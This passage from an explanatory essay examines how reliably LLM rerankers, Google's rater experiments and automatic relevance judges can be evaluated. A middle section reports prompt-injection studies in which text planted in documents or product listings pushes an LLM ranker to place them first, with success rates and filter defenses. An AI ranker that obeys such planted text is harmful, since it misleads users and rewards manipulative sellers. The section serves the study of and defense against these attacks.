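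Small differences in a ranking can also change what an AI assistant tells its user. In another test, a second language model answered questions using the five passages the scorer ranked highest. Between two random orders of the same candidates, its answer changed 12.5% of the time with the most stable trained scorer and 17.7% with the least stable.

The researchers also replaced one of the 100 candidates with the next document on BM25's list. This changed the untrained model's top ten (not counting the two documents involved) for about 75% of queries, although average nDCG@10 moved by only 0.001. Changing the placeholder digit in each slot of the answer form from 0 to 3 cut the untrained model's nDCG@10 from 0.37 to 0.20.

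### Contradictory preferences

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found similar instability in recommendations of films and books. They gave lists of 25 candidates, each in 20 random orders, to three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Without any correction, mean tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that on average 15 to 21% of pairs switched order between two of a model's rankings of the same list.

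They also checked how the positions of two items in the prompt affect their ranking. They divided the prompt into regions such as the beginning, middle and end, and measured how often one item beat the other for each combination of regions. If a film beats its rival 80% of the time in one combination and 30% in another, the pair's instability is 0.5. A ranker that ignored order would score 0. The average over all pairs was between 0.39 and 0.54. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of position, because three regions make nine combinations and 20 orders provide only about two observations of each.

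STELLA, a method that tries to correct for position, had the best hit rate for every model and both datasets. With the smallest model, its top five included a film that the user later rated in 59% of cases, compared with 56% without STELLA. But it was also the least predictable ranker in the study. Its rankings under different candidate orders were almost unrelated, with a mean tau below 0.13. A company that chose its ranker by hit rate would have missed this, because hit rate only checks whether at least one good item reaches the top five.

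A ranker whose answers never contradict each other can still be unpredictable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that picks a random order and answers every comparison according to it. Its answers are consistent within a run, but the next run may produce a completely different ranking. When they had language models compare homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, Llama's answers were the least contradictory within a run, while Qwen's agreed best between runs.

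### Three remedies and what they cost

Averaging scores over several random orders is the most direct remedy, because the average gets closer to *μ* as the number of orders grows. If the orders are independent, the typical residual shrinks with the square root of their number, so ten orders cut it by about two thirds. However, ten orders also require ten times as many model runs per search.

Training can reduce order dependence without this extra work. Frohmann and colleagues showed the model each group of 20 documents in two orders and penalized it for differences between the two sets of scores. They also penalized scores that strayed from relevance grades a copy of the model had produced beforehand. Without this second penalty, the model learned to give consistent scores unrelated to relevance. Using two orders roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and the full run took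 about 90 GPU-hours.

| Scorer | Model runs per group | nDCG@10 | Pairs that swap (τ-PSI) | Overlap of kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 |
| Untrained, averaged over ten orders | 10 | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.707 |
| Trained on grades from one order | 1 | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 |
| Trained on grades averaged over ten orders | 1 | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 |
| Trained for consistency | 1 | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 |

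Training for consistency made a single run more stable than an average of ten runs of the untrained model. Averaging the trained model's results over ten candidate orders raised the overlap to 0.95. When the researchers replaced a candidate, which the training hadn't covered, the top ten changed for 36% of queries instead of 75%. But the training didn't help when they renamed the labels that identify documents in the prompt, so a ranker that is stable under one harmless change may not be stable under others.

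A third remedy is to build a model that cannot use the order. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes such a model, InvariRank. It blocks every connection between candidates, so each candidate's score depends only on its own text, the instructions and the user's history. It also gives every candidate the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the history. Mean tau rose to between 0.98 and 0.99. In theory it should be exactly 1, but rounding errors may swap candidates with nearly equal scores.

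InvariRank loses some quality compared with ordinary training. With a small Llama model, nDCG@10 for films fell from 0.85 to 0.82, and with Mistral it fell from 0.46 to 0.42 for books. The model can no longer compare candidates, so it cannot, for example, detect near-duplicates. In return, adding, removing or rewriting one candidate cannot change the score of any other, even for untested inputs. This guarantee does not cover how rewriting a document will change that document's own score. X scores the posts in its feed independently in a similar way.

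The design also can't simply be added to an existing model. When Frohmann and colleagues added a related mechanism to their untrained scorer, nDCG@10 on one collection fell by 0.12 and the rankings became more sensitive to order.

Scoring one document per prompt also avoids order effects. In tests, this was about as accurate for ordinary passages as scoring 20 together, but scoring them together took 45% less time per query. It also raised nDCG@10 by 0.043 for questions whose answers combine facts from several passages.

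### Does the usual order solve the problem?

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work on search at Alibaba, found in *ResRank* that reversing the order of the candidates lowered their reranker's nDCG@10 by more than 6 points on a 100-point scale. Random orders scored between the original and reversed orders. They argue that this matters less in practice because the retriever already delivers its list in rough order of relevance.

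That is a reasonable defense of average quality, but it doesn't hold for every system. In Frohmann and colleagues' untrained scorer, BM25's order gave an nDCG@10 of 0.370, better than the reversed order (0.347) but worse than random orders (0.415). The cause was the split into five groups. The first group held BM25's top 20 documents and the last its bottom 20, and a grade of 2 in one group did not mean the same as a grade of 2 in another. Assigning the documents to the groups in turn raised the score to 0.422 but did not make the results more stable under reshuffling.

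A fixed candidate order also makes a ranking repeatable but doesn't make it predictable. If a shop owner edits a listing, the retriever may move it from ninth to fourth place, which changes the order of the candidates in the prompt. Predicting the result then requires knowing how the reranker responds to both the new order and the new wording.

### The same prompt twice

Even an identical prompt can produce different outputs. Many language models choose each word partly at random. Setting their "temperature" to zero turns this off, but outputs from cloud services can still vary. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes personal details from medical notes, lists reasons for this. Processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and requests may go to different hardware. If one word changes early in a long answer,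 everything after it can change too.

How much reordering adds to the variation from rerunning the same prompt depends on the system. Frohmann and colleagues' scorers don't choose words at random, and they reproduced 98.5% of the kept set when the order stayed the same, so reshuffling changed the results far more than rerunning did. Random word choice was a larger factor in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025), in which a model repeatedly judged a relevant document in a batch of ten. The variance of its yes-or-no judgments was 0.062 for identical prompts, 0.103 when the order changed, and 0.113 when the other documents changed as well. Accuracy was 27 or 28% in all three conditions.

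Averages can hide this variation too. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a language model that judges chatbots' answers. Repeating the test unchanged moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes. Even someone who knows the exact prompt will sometimes be wrong when predicting such a system's output for a single input.

### Rewriting a product listing

Sellers control the wording of their listings but not their position in the prompt. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well common advice on wording works. For each of 2,000 shopping requests, they gathered ten Amazon listings and had a language model rewrite one of them. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite.

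The researchers tried fifteen styles of rewriting, most of them based on marketers' tips. Only four did as well as or better than just asking for a description that would rank higher, and even those gained little. People's intuitions about what raises a listing's rank were mostly wrong. The popular tip of using a confident, authoritative tone lowered a listing by 1.4 places on average when GPT-5 did the ranking. A style that worked for one ranker could also hurt with another. Rare vocabulary raised a listing by 0.4 places with Gemini but lowered it by 0.8 with Claude.

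An automated search for better rewriting instructions started from fifteen different styles and repeatedly led to factual, easily scanned text that used the words buyers would search for. The new instructions improved the average result in 63 of 75 combinations of style and ranker, and also helped with two rankers the search had not used. This pattern predicts how rankers will respond to new inputs, but only on average.

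Individual results varied much more. When GPT-5 both rewrote and ranked the listings, the average gain was 0.41 places, with a standard error of 0.07. With 2,000 listings, this implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3 places, so some listings must have dropped after rewriting. Some of that spread is run-to-run variation.

### Text written to raise a document's rank

Documents can contain text meant to influence the ranker rather than inform the reader. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added such text to documents and counted how often the altered document ranked first. Across eight models, this happened between about 3% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, the text and whether the ranker compared two documents or several. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini ranked the altered document first more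 than 97% of the time in five of six settings. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better, wherever those appear.

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B and Flan-T5-XL, an older type of model, both had an nDCG@10 of 0.695 on unaltered documents. The researchers then added text to every irrelevant document in the candidate lists. Averaged over the different versions of the added text, Llama's score fell to 0.285, far below the 0.506 that BM25 achieved with no reranker, while Flan-T5-XL's stayed at 0.700. This test is much harsher than anything a single dishonest seller could do, but no one could have predicted from the scores on unaltered documents that only Llama's would collapse.

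Commercial models are also vulnerable. Search Engine Journal's *How Researchers Reverse-Engineered LLMs For A Ranking Experiment* reported on CORE, a study of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3. Its automated search for persuasive text moved the last-ranked item to first place in about 77 to 82% of cases when it could query the target model, and in 30 to 34% when it had to rely on a smaller stand-in model. The researchers supplied the candidates and did not test any consumer product, so these rates may not apply to a shopping assistant that finds its own candidates and adapts to the user.

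Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *GEO-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain fivefold.

A ranker can score well on benchmarks and still fail in these ways, because a benchmark samples ordinary inputs while an attacker searches for unusual ones. Suppose one in 10,000 possible wordings would wrongly push a listing to the top. An engineer who tests 1,000 random wordings has a 90% chance of finding none of them. A seller whose program tries 50,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and a program that learns from each attempt needs far fewer. High average quality is therefore weak evidence of how the ranker will handle inputs chosen to make it fail.

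Defenses can remove much of the advantage. Bagga and colleagues added a sentence to the ranker's instructions telling it to lower and report listings that looked manipulative. Openly manipulative listings then tended to lose places. In an automated search for instructions that would avoid detection, most drifted towards plain factual writing, with only small gains in rank. This is encouraging, but the search sought one set of instructions for all listings, and CORE's approach of tailoring text to each item is probably harder to defend against.

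In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a separate filter on 1,152 texts they produced with CORE's method. A language model scores each listing for five kinds of persuasion, such as disparaging named competitors, and the system moves suspicious listings to the bottom. The filter detected 90 to 96% of the manipulated texts, and the share that reached the top three fell from 57% to 7%. Paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked a similar share of attacks but pushed 4 to 4.5% of unmanipulated listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the filter.

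The filter was weaker on web pages, where it caught only half of one kind of attack, and it missed most texts that raised a listing's rank without openly arguing for it. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts, which would mean 12,000 wrongly demoted listings in a catalogue of a million. The system records the reason for each flag so that sellers can appeal. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, which may have made detection easier. The researchers' affiliations include TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the filter.

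## Google's human raters and live experiments

Google's engineers find out what a change to the ranker will do by testing it rather than by theoretical analysis. They compare results with and without the change, first on queries that raters have judged and then with a small share of real users. These tests measure a change's average effect quite precisely, but they are much less useful for finding rare failures or predicting what will happen to one particular query.

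### One change from idea to launch

In 2017, Google's engineers proposed cutting the click data in Navboost from 18 months to 13. Less data would be faster to process but might make the results worse. Navboost is one of the easiest parts of the ranker to understand because it is a table of counts. Although an engineer could calculate how any one entry would change, nobody could work out the effect on billions of searches, so Google ran three kinds of experiments.

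Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that, for the first kind of test, Google keeps sets of, say, 15,000 queries whose results raters have already judged. An engineer runs the changed ranker on a set. Most results are unchanged or only reordered, so Google sends raters only the new ones. The engineer then compares the set's new score with its old one. These tests need little or no approval, because Google wants engineers to try many ideas.

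The second kind was a side-by-side test, in which raters saw the results with and without the change and said which were better. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) described a typical rating task as covering a few hundred queries. Side-by-side tests are slower because people have to judge every pair of result lists.

The third kind was a live experiment. Usually, a small group of users gets the change and a control group doesn't. The group that gets the change usually starts at 0.1% of people, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. Google then compares the groups on measures such as what people click, how long they take to click, and how often they give up on a query.

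For Navboost, the engineers merged the two versions' results into one list and used clicks to decide which version was better. In a simple form of this method, a program takes results from the two rankings in turn, skips repeats, and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result. It has to vary which ranking goes first, because people click higher results more often regardless of quality. Google had run into this problem with an early signal that compared how often users clicked a link with how often they saw it. According to notes of Nayak's 2025 call, which the U.S. Department of Justice published as a trial exhibit, the signal favored links already at the top until an engineer corrected it for position.

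Google launched the smaller Navboost table because it made processing faster and Google found no meaningful change in search quality. Google says publicly that it doesn't launch a change unless it can show that the change makes things better for people. Nayak testified that launch decisions also take account of computing capacity, delay and complexity.

"No meaningful change" refers to the average. A query that users had last entered 15 months earlier lost all its Navboost data, so its results may well have changed.

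Google has published counts for each stage. The 2019 counts come from Sullivan, and the 2023 counts were still on Google's testing page in July 2026.

| Stage | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | more than 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Launches | about 3,600 | 4,781 |

The two kinds of tests with raters roughly doubled, while the number of live experiments hardly changed. In 2023, Google ran about 150 quality tests for every launch. It averaged 13 launches a day, so findings about a query's results may soon be out of date, even if many launches had nothing to do with ranking.

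### The Information Satisfaction score

Google's main measure of search quality is the Information Satisfaction score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100. It is based on ratings from about 16,000 people around the world, who study about 160 pages of guidelines and take a test on them. They judge how well each result fits the query and how reliable its source is. For the query "carrot cake recipe", Sullivan wrote, a rater might consider whether the instructions are easy to follow and look up whether the author has any cooking credentials. Google combines the ratings into a score for each query and then into a score for the whole set of queries.

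One version of the score covers only the top five positions. Douglas Oard, an expert witness for the plaintiffs in the antitrust case, gave their weights as 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2 in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023). If the score is a simple weighted average, a query with a useless first result and four perfect ones below it scores 56. In a set of 15,000 queries, a drop from 100 to 56 on one query lowers the average by 0.003 points.

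To give the court a sense of the scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would cost about half a point. The loss is probably so small because another decent page usually moves up to take Wikipedia's place. But half a point can also come about in other ways. For 15,000 equally weighted queries, it amounts to 7,500 points in total, and all of these patterns add up to that:

| What happens to the 15,000 queries | Change in the average |
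|---|---|
| All of them lose half a point | −0.5 |
| 3,000 lose 2.5 points each | −0.5 |
| 1,000 lose 20 points each and 500 gain 25 | −0.5 |
| 75 fall from 100 to 0 | −0.5 |

In the last pattern, one query in 200 goes from perfect to useless. Google currently handles about 14 billion searches a day, so this would ruin about 70 million of them, yet the score would be the same as if every search had become very slightly worse.

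The average does seem to matter to users. Google ran experiments on whether people search more when IS rises, and found a roughly linear relationship over the range tested. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that this was remarkable, since users don't know that anything has changed. The analysts cautioned that the relationship might not hold for much larger changes. Nayak also accepted that specific users may be dissatisfied even when IS improves.

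### What a clean sample can't rule out

Suppose raters check 15,000 random queries and find no serious failures at all. The true failure rate *p* could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the failures by luck. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{15{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{15{,}000}=0.02\%$$

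At a rate of 0.02%, 200,000 of every billion searches would fail, or nearly 3 million a day for Google. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower.

The calculation assumes that Google draws the queries at random from the same mix of searches that people will make in the future. It also assumes that raters recognize every failure, and that neither the ranker nor the web changes after the test. If raters spotted only half the failures, the limit would double to 0.04%.

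A bigger sample lowers the limit but increases the work in proportion. The next table assumes that one rater spends three minutes on each of the top five results and that Google divides the work equally among 16,000 raters.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean queries needed | Work per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 200 per million | 15,000 | 14 minutes |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 47 hours |
| 1 per billion | 3 billion | 23 years, full time |

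Even the middle row would take all the raters more than a week of full-time work for one version of the ranker. Language models can rate results much more cheaply, though they also make mistakes. Some methods try to estimate rare failures from small tests.

### The "dvm" example

The sample can also contain too few examples of a problem for engineers to notice it. This happened with the veterinarians' "dvm" pages, which had only a couple of relevant examples among the 15,000 rated queries. Lehman (2023) noted in *Unified Click Prediction*, a set of internal Google slides, that the click data contained about a million examples, roughly as many as all of Google's human ratings combined.

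If a pattern occurs twice in 15,000 queries on average, about 14% of sets that size won't contain it. When a set does contain two examples and both pages look too low, this could easily be a coincidence. Fixing the problem would also barely affect the score, since a 10-point gain on each query would raise the set's average by about 0.001.

Two examples are also weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Two in 15,000 is one query in 7,500, which would be nearly 2 million searches a day at Google's current volume. But Lehman's slides give the total number of clicks as about 100 billion, and a million of those is only one in 100,000. Comparing clicks with queries may explain some of the difference, but an estimate based on two cases could easily be wrong by a large factor.

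Lehman thought a million ratings were more than enough to tune the curves of hand-built signals, but that they gave only a "low-resolution picture" of how people use search results. A curve with two or three settings can go wrong in only a few ways, and a few thousand ratings will reveal most of them. But a network with millions of weights can learn to rank results differently for veterinarians, dentists and thousands of other topics, and it could be wrong on any of them. As Google moves more of its ranking to such networks, the same number of rated queries covers a smaller share of the possible errors.

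### Where raters go wrong

A larger sample doesn't help if the raters themselves misjudge the results. Oard's slides quote internal Google documents from 2018 and 2021 that list three weaknesses:

- Raters may not understand technical queries. Another Google presentation pointed out that users may have years of experience with a topic, while raters have only a few minutes to grasp it.
- Raters can't accurately judge how popular something is. A rater who has never heard of either of two singers with the same name can't easily tell which one most people are looking for.
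- Raters don't always pay enough attention to how recent a result is, or don't know what was happening when somebody made the search, so they undervalue fresh results.

Google uses the query "nice pictures" to show how a rater's judgment can go out of date. People who type it usually want attractive images, but on the day of the attack in Nice, France, most wanted news and pictures from the city. A rater who saw the query a month earlier would have been right to approve the attractive images. To handle such changes, Google uses a system called Instant Glue, which collects users' clicks and other actions from the past 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes. It can remove the attractive images from the results.

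At the trial, the government's lawyer brought up somebody who wants to hang a 500-pound picture and has done it before, which a rater probably hasn't. Nayak replied that raters should put themselves in the place of a typical user, who hasn't done it either. That is a sensible way to measure average quality, but it makes the score less informative about expert users.

Raters also judge results as they appear on a phone, a choice Google made some years before the trial. A fault that occurs only on desktop computers could therefore go unnoticed.

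Sullivan wrote that Google doesn't use ratings directly to rank pages, but Google does use them to train its neural networks, including RankBrain and DeepRank. If raters consistently overrate a certain kind of page, a network may learn to rank such pages higher. The IS score would then go up, because it comes from raters with the same bias.

### Why Google doesn't rely on clicks alone

Clicks avoid some of these problems, since users know what they wanted. Clicks are also far more numerous. A live experiment on 0.1% of users covers about 14 million searches a day, over 900 times as many as a 15,000-query set.

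But clicks measure what attracts people, which isn't always what helps them. Nayak told the court that live experiments can be extremely misleading, for example with clickbait. When Google ranks clickbait lower, some users keep looking for it, so the change appears harmful. Small improvements in page quality therefore tend to make the results of live experiments slightly worse. Lehman warned that ranking purely by predicted clicks would promote pornography and push down official pages.

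Google tries to reduce this problem by choosing better measures. According to a 2016 slide reproduced by Search Engine Land, live experiments measure "position weighted long clicks". A long click is one where the user stays on the page instead of coming straight back. This measure penalizes a page that disappoints people immediately, but not one that holds their attention with a false story.

Rare failures are also hard to see in the averages from a live experiment. Suppose users click a result in 60% of searches, and a change breaks one search in 5,000 so badly that nobody clicks anything. The overall click rate falls by 0.012 percentage points. In one day of data with 14 million searches in each group, chance typically moves the difference by about 0.02 points, so the experiment wouldn't reveal the problem that day, even though it would affect 2,800 searches. If the broken searches instead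 show an appealing hoax, the click rate may go up.

### Why comparing two versions is easier

Google's engineers can reasonably reply that they only need to know whether a new version of the ranker is better than the current one, not how it handles every query. That comparison is much easier to make because, as Nayak pointed out, most changes alter only a few results.

Suppose a change affects 2% of queries, or 300 in a set of 15,000, and typically moves their scores 10 points up or down. Suppose also that scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 25 points. If Google tested the old and new versions on separate samples of 15,000 queries, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of 0.29 points. If it tested both on the same 15,000 queries, the standard error would be 0.012 points, because the 14,700 queries with unchanged results would add no random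 error to the comparison. Google would need 625 times as many queries to get this precision from separate samples.

Figures from the trial show a smaller advantage in the same direction. Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, compared Google with a version in which engineers had retrained six components on less user data. According to Oard's slides, the difference was 0.113 points, plus or minus 0.117. The difference between Google and Bing, whose results overlap much less, was 3.924 points, plus or minus 0.328.

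Google can also send raters only the queries that a change affects, as it did in the synonym test that Huffman described. If a change affects one query in 1,000, a random set of 15,000 contains only about 15 of them. Computers can instead run both versions on millions of queries, and raters can then judge 1,000 queries whose results differ. If none of them fails, the change has caused failures in at most 0.3% of affected queries, or 3,000 per billion searches. That limit is 67 times lower than the one from 15,000 random queries, and it takes a fifteenth of the rating work.

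I would therefore be wrong to treat the 0.02% limit as the best that Google can do.

However, the lower limit applies only to failures that the change introduces. A failure present in both versions doesn't show up in a comparison, so it can persist through thousands of launches.

The advantage of testing both versions on the same queries also shrinks when a change affects many queries, as replacing a large neural network may do. This method is 25 times as precise as using separate samples when a change affects 2% of queries, but less than 5 times as precise when it affects 60%. Google's plans to rebuild its search system around language models would probably involve such widespread changes.

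### The Holocaust-denial result

In December 2016, newspapers reported that Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a page denying it. According to the notes of Nayak's call, the query was "did the Holocaust occur", and Google changed its ranking so that reliable results appear first. Nayak used the case to explain that varied results help with a query like "Michael Jordan", a name several well-known people share, but that a question about an established historical fact doesn't call for a mix of true and false answers.

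In 2017, Google also added more detailed examples of low-quality pages to its guidelines for raters, including misleading information, unexpected offensive results and hoaxes, according to a later Google post.

This failure probably wasn't caused by too small a sample. In April 2017 Ben Gomes, then a vice president of engineering at Google, wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. A random set of 15,000 queries would contain about 37 of these. Raters had probably seen many such results, but the guidelines may not have told them clearly enough to mark the pages down. Without clear instructions, raters could have given a page that denies the Holocaust a high rating because it was closely related to the question.

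Even with perfectly accurate ratings, the average would have moved very little. If each of the 37 queries had a useless first result and four perfect ones, the set's score would be 0.11 points lower, about a fifth of the drop from removing Wikipedia. Engineers could have found the problem by reading the worst-scoring queries, which Nayak said they often do, but only if raters had given the useless pages low scores.

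### The AI Overviews errors

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to all users in the United States. Within days, people shared screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to put glue on pizza and to eat a rock a day. Some other widely shared screenshots were fake.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on May 30 that Google had tested the feature extensively before launch by trying to make it fail, checking samples of typical queries, and running experiments on live traffic. But this was not the same as having millions of people use it for many novel searches, some of which seemed designed to produce errors. Before the screenshots spread, hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat. Few serious pages discuss the question, and the system had relied on a satirical article republished by a geology software company. The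 glue advice came from a discussion forum.

Reid also wrote that Google had found harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content for fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure doesn't cover every wrong answer. At one in 7 million, a random set of 15,000 queries would have about a 0.2% chance of containing at least one case, and Google would need to check about 21 million queries for a 95% chance of finding one.

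A larger sample of past searches might still have missed the rock question, because the launch changed what people typed. Once users knew that the feature could give funny answers, they looked for questions that would produce them. The 0.02% limit no longer holds, because it assumes that future queries resemble the sample.

Google made more than a dozen changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, limited the use of satire, and relied less on users' posts where they could lead to misleading advice. Such rules also apply to questions nobody has asked yet, unlike a correction to a single answer, but only if Google's systems correctly recognize a nonsensical question or a satirical page.

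## Language models as substitutes for human raters

A language model can label search results far faster and more cheaply than a person. If its labels are good enough, a search company can use it to check many more queries than its raters could, which makes rare failures easier to find. The labels also have to be right about those failures, which is harder to show.

### Bing's automated labels

Microsoft's Bing search engine has used language models alongside expert human labelers for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft chose the model's prompt. The company collected about 2.5 million pairs of results in which a real searcher had rated one above the other, then tried different prompts and kept the one whose labels best matched the searchers'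 preferences.

| Labeler | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Microsoft published only relative figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the language model's labels are wrong. Still, retraining parts of Bing's ranker on those labels improved relevance as much as about six months of ordinary work.

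The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from a public collection. They measured its agreement with human assessors by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels that match and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across 32 versions of the prompt, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. In an older study, kappa between two groups of trained human assessors was 0.52, so the best prompts did about as well as a second human assessor.

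The researchers then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do better, or why, but testing showed them which did. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the documents, the version that did best on one half also beat the original prompt on the other half.

### The TREC 2024 comparison

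The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of tests. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compares human and automatic labels from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents that a search system finds.

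Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's results for all the queries. The 301 queries came from recent Bing logs, so it was unlikely that any model had seen relevance labels for them in training. For each query, the organizers pooled the top 20 passages from each run, which gave about 360 different passages on average. They then used UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's method (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), to grade every passage from 0 to 3 with GPT-4o. NIST's assessors graded the full pools for 27 queries without seeing UMBRELA's labels. This produced roughly 9,000 human labels and 108,000 automatic ones.

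The researchers scored every run on the 27 shared queries, once with each set of labels, and compared the two rankings of runs using Kendall's tau.

| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over 27 queries | Tau for a single query, on average |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 (share of relevant passages found) | 0.929 | 0.829 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.890 means the two sets of labels disagreed about which run was better in 5.5% of pairs. For a single query, they disagreed about 22% of the time. When the researchers averaged over only nine queries, tau for nDCG@20 was 0.77.

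NIST's assessors were generally stricter than UMBRELA. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but the assessors gave the second-highest grade to another 384 that UMBRELA had graded highest. Sometimes UMBRELA drew an inference that the assessor didn't accept. One passage described the Roman general Marius without naming him, and UMBRELA gave it the top grade while the assessor marked it irrelevant. The assessors also made questionable choices, such as giving the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast".

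Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking whole systems. They tried having people correct its labels or grade only the passages it labeled relevant, but neither brought the ranking of systems noticeably closer to the fully human one. The study had no second group of assessors, so it doesn't show how much two groups would have disagreed. In an older test cited by Thomas and colleagues, rankings of systems based on different people's labels correlated with a tau of 0.94.

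### How poor labels can still pick the better system

Suppose rankers H and K each return one result for each of ten queries. Human raters find 8 of H's results relevant and 4 of K's. Two automatic judges label the same 20 results, and each agrees with the human raters on 14 of them.

| Labels from | Relevant results from H | Relevant results from K | Labels matching the raters' | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
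| Human raters | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Judge with scattered errors | 7 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 0.38 |
| Judge with one-sided errors | 5 | 7 | 14 of 20 | 0.38 |

The first judge wrongly rejects two of H's relevant results and accepts one irrelevant one. For K, it rejects one relevant result and accepts two irrelevant ones. These mistakes partly cancel out, so H still wins. The other judge makes three mistakes against H and three in favor of K, which reverses the result. Each judge makes six mistakes and, like the raters, calls 12 of the 20 results relevant, so both have an expected chance agreement of 0.52 and the same kappa.

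A thousand queries would cancel out scattered mistakes more reliably, but if the mistakes were one-sided, they would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

UMBRELA's mistakes on ordinary TREC runs seem to be mostly scattered. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its kappa with human assessors was only 0.42 to 0.50 on five earlier TREC collections. Its rankings of systems still had a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 with the human rankings on a measure covering the top 100 results.

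None of this helps much with a single query, because there is nothing to average over. When Thomas and colleagues ordered 250 queries by how badly systems did on them, the ordering based on GPT-4's labels and the one based on human labels had a tau of only 0.42 to 0.44. An engineer looking for the ranker's worst failures would therefore get a rather different list from each set of labels.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

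TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with long, many-sided questions (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Twelve groups submitted 46 retrieval runs. For 22 questions, NIST's assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the question each one answered. The automatic labels came from several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

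Agreement on the overall ranking of systems was again high. The same ten runs had the highest published nDCG@30 scores under both kinds of labels, with the same runs in first and second place, but 11 of the 45 pairs within those ten switched order, which gives a tau of 0.51. Automatic labels worked well for separating strong systems from weak ones but were much less reliable for choosing between two strong ones, which is the choice a company usually faces.

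Agreement on single labels was low. Five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic labels, and the best set matched the assessors' exact grade 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Another set matched 32% of the time but had a kappa of 0, a result a program could get by giving every passage the same common grade. Agreement was low partly because a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between relevant and irrelevant.

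Results also vary with the task and the measure. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) covers another TREC track, which is about helping people judge whether news is trustworthy. The automatic and human rankings of systems had a tau of 0.68 in one comparison and 0.87 in another. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which automatic and human labels produced similar rankings of systems by nDCG@10, but not by the share of the top ten results that were relevant.

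### When the judge resembles the ranker

A ranker and an automatic judge both estimate how relevant a document is to a query. If they rely on similar models, the same error that led the ranker to put a result first may also lead the judge to rate it as relevant.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They compared BM25, seven rerankers that used language models, and six artificial rankings made from human labels. One of the six put BM25's top 100 results in the best possible order according to those labels, and the other five contained deliberate mistakes. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores for 43 queries:

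| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Reranker using FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Reranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Best order according to human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

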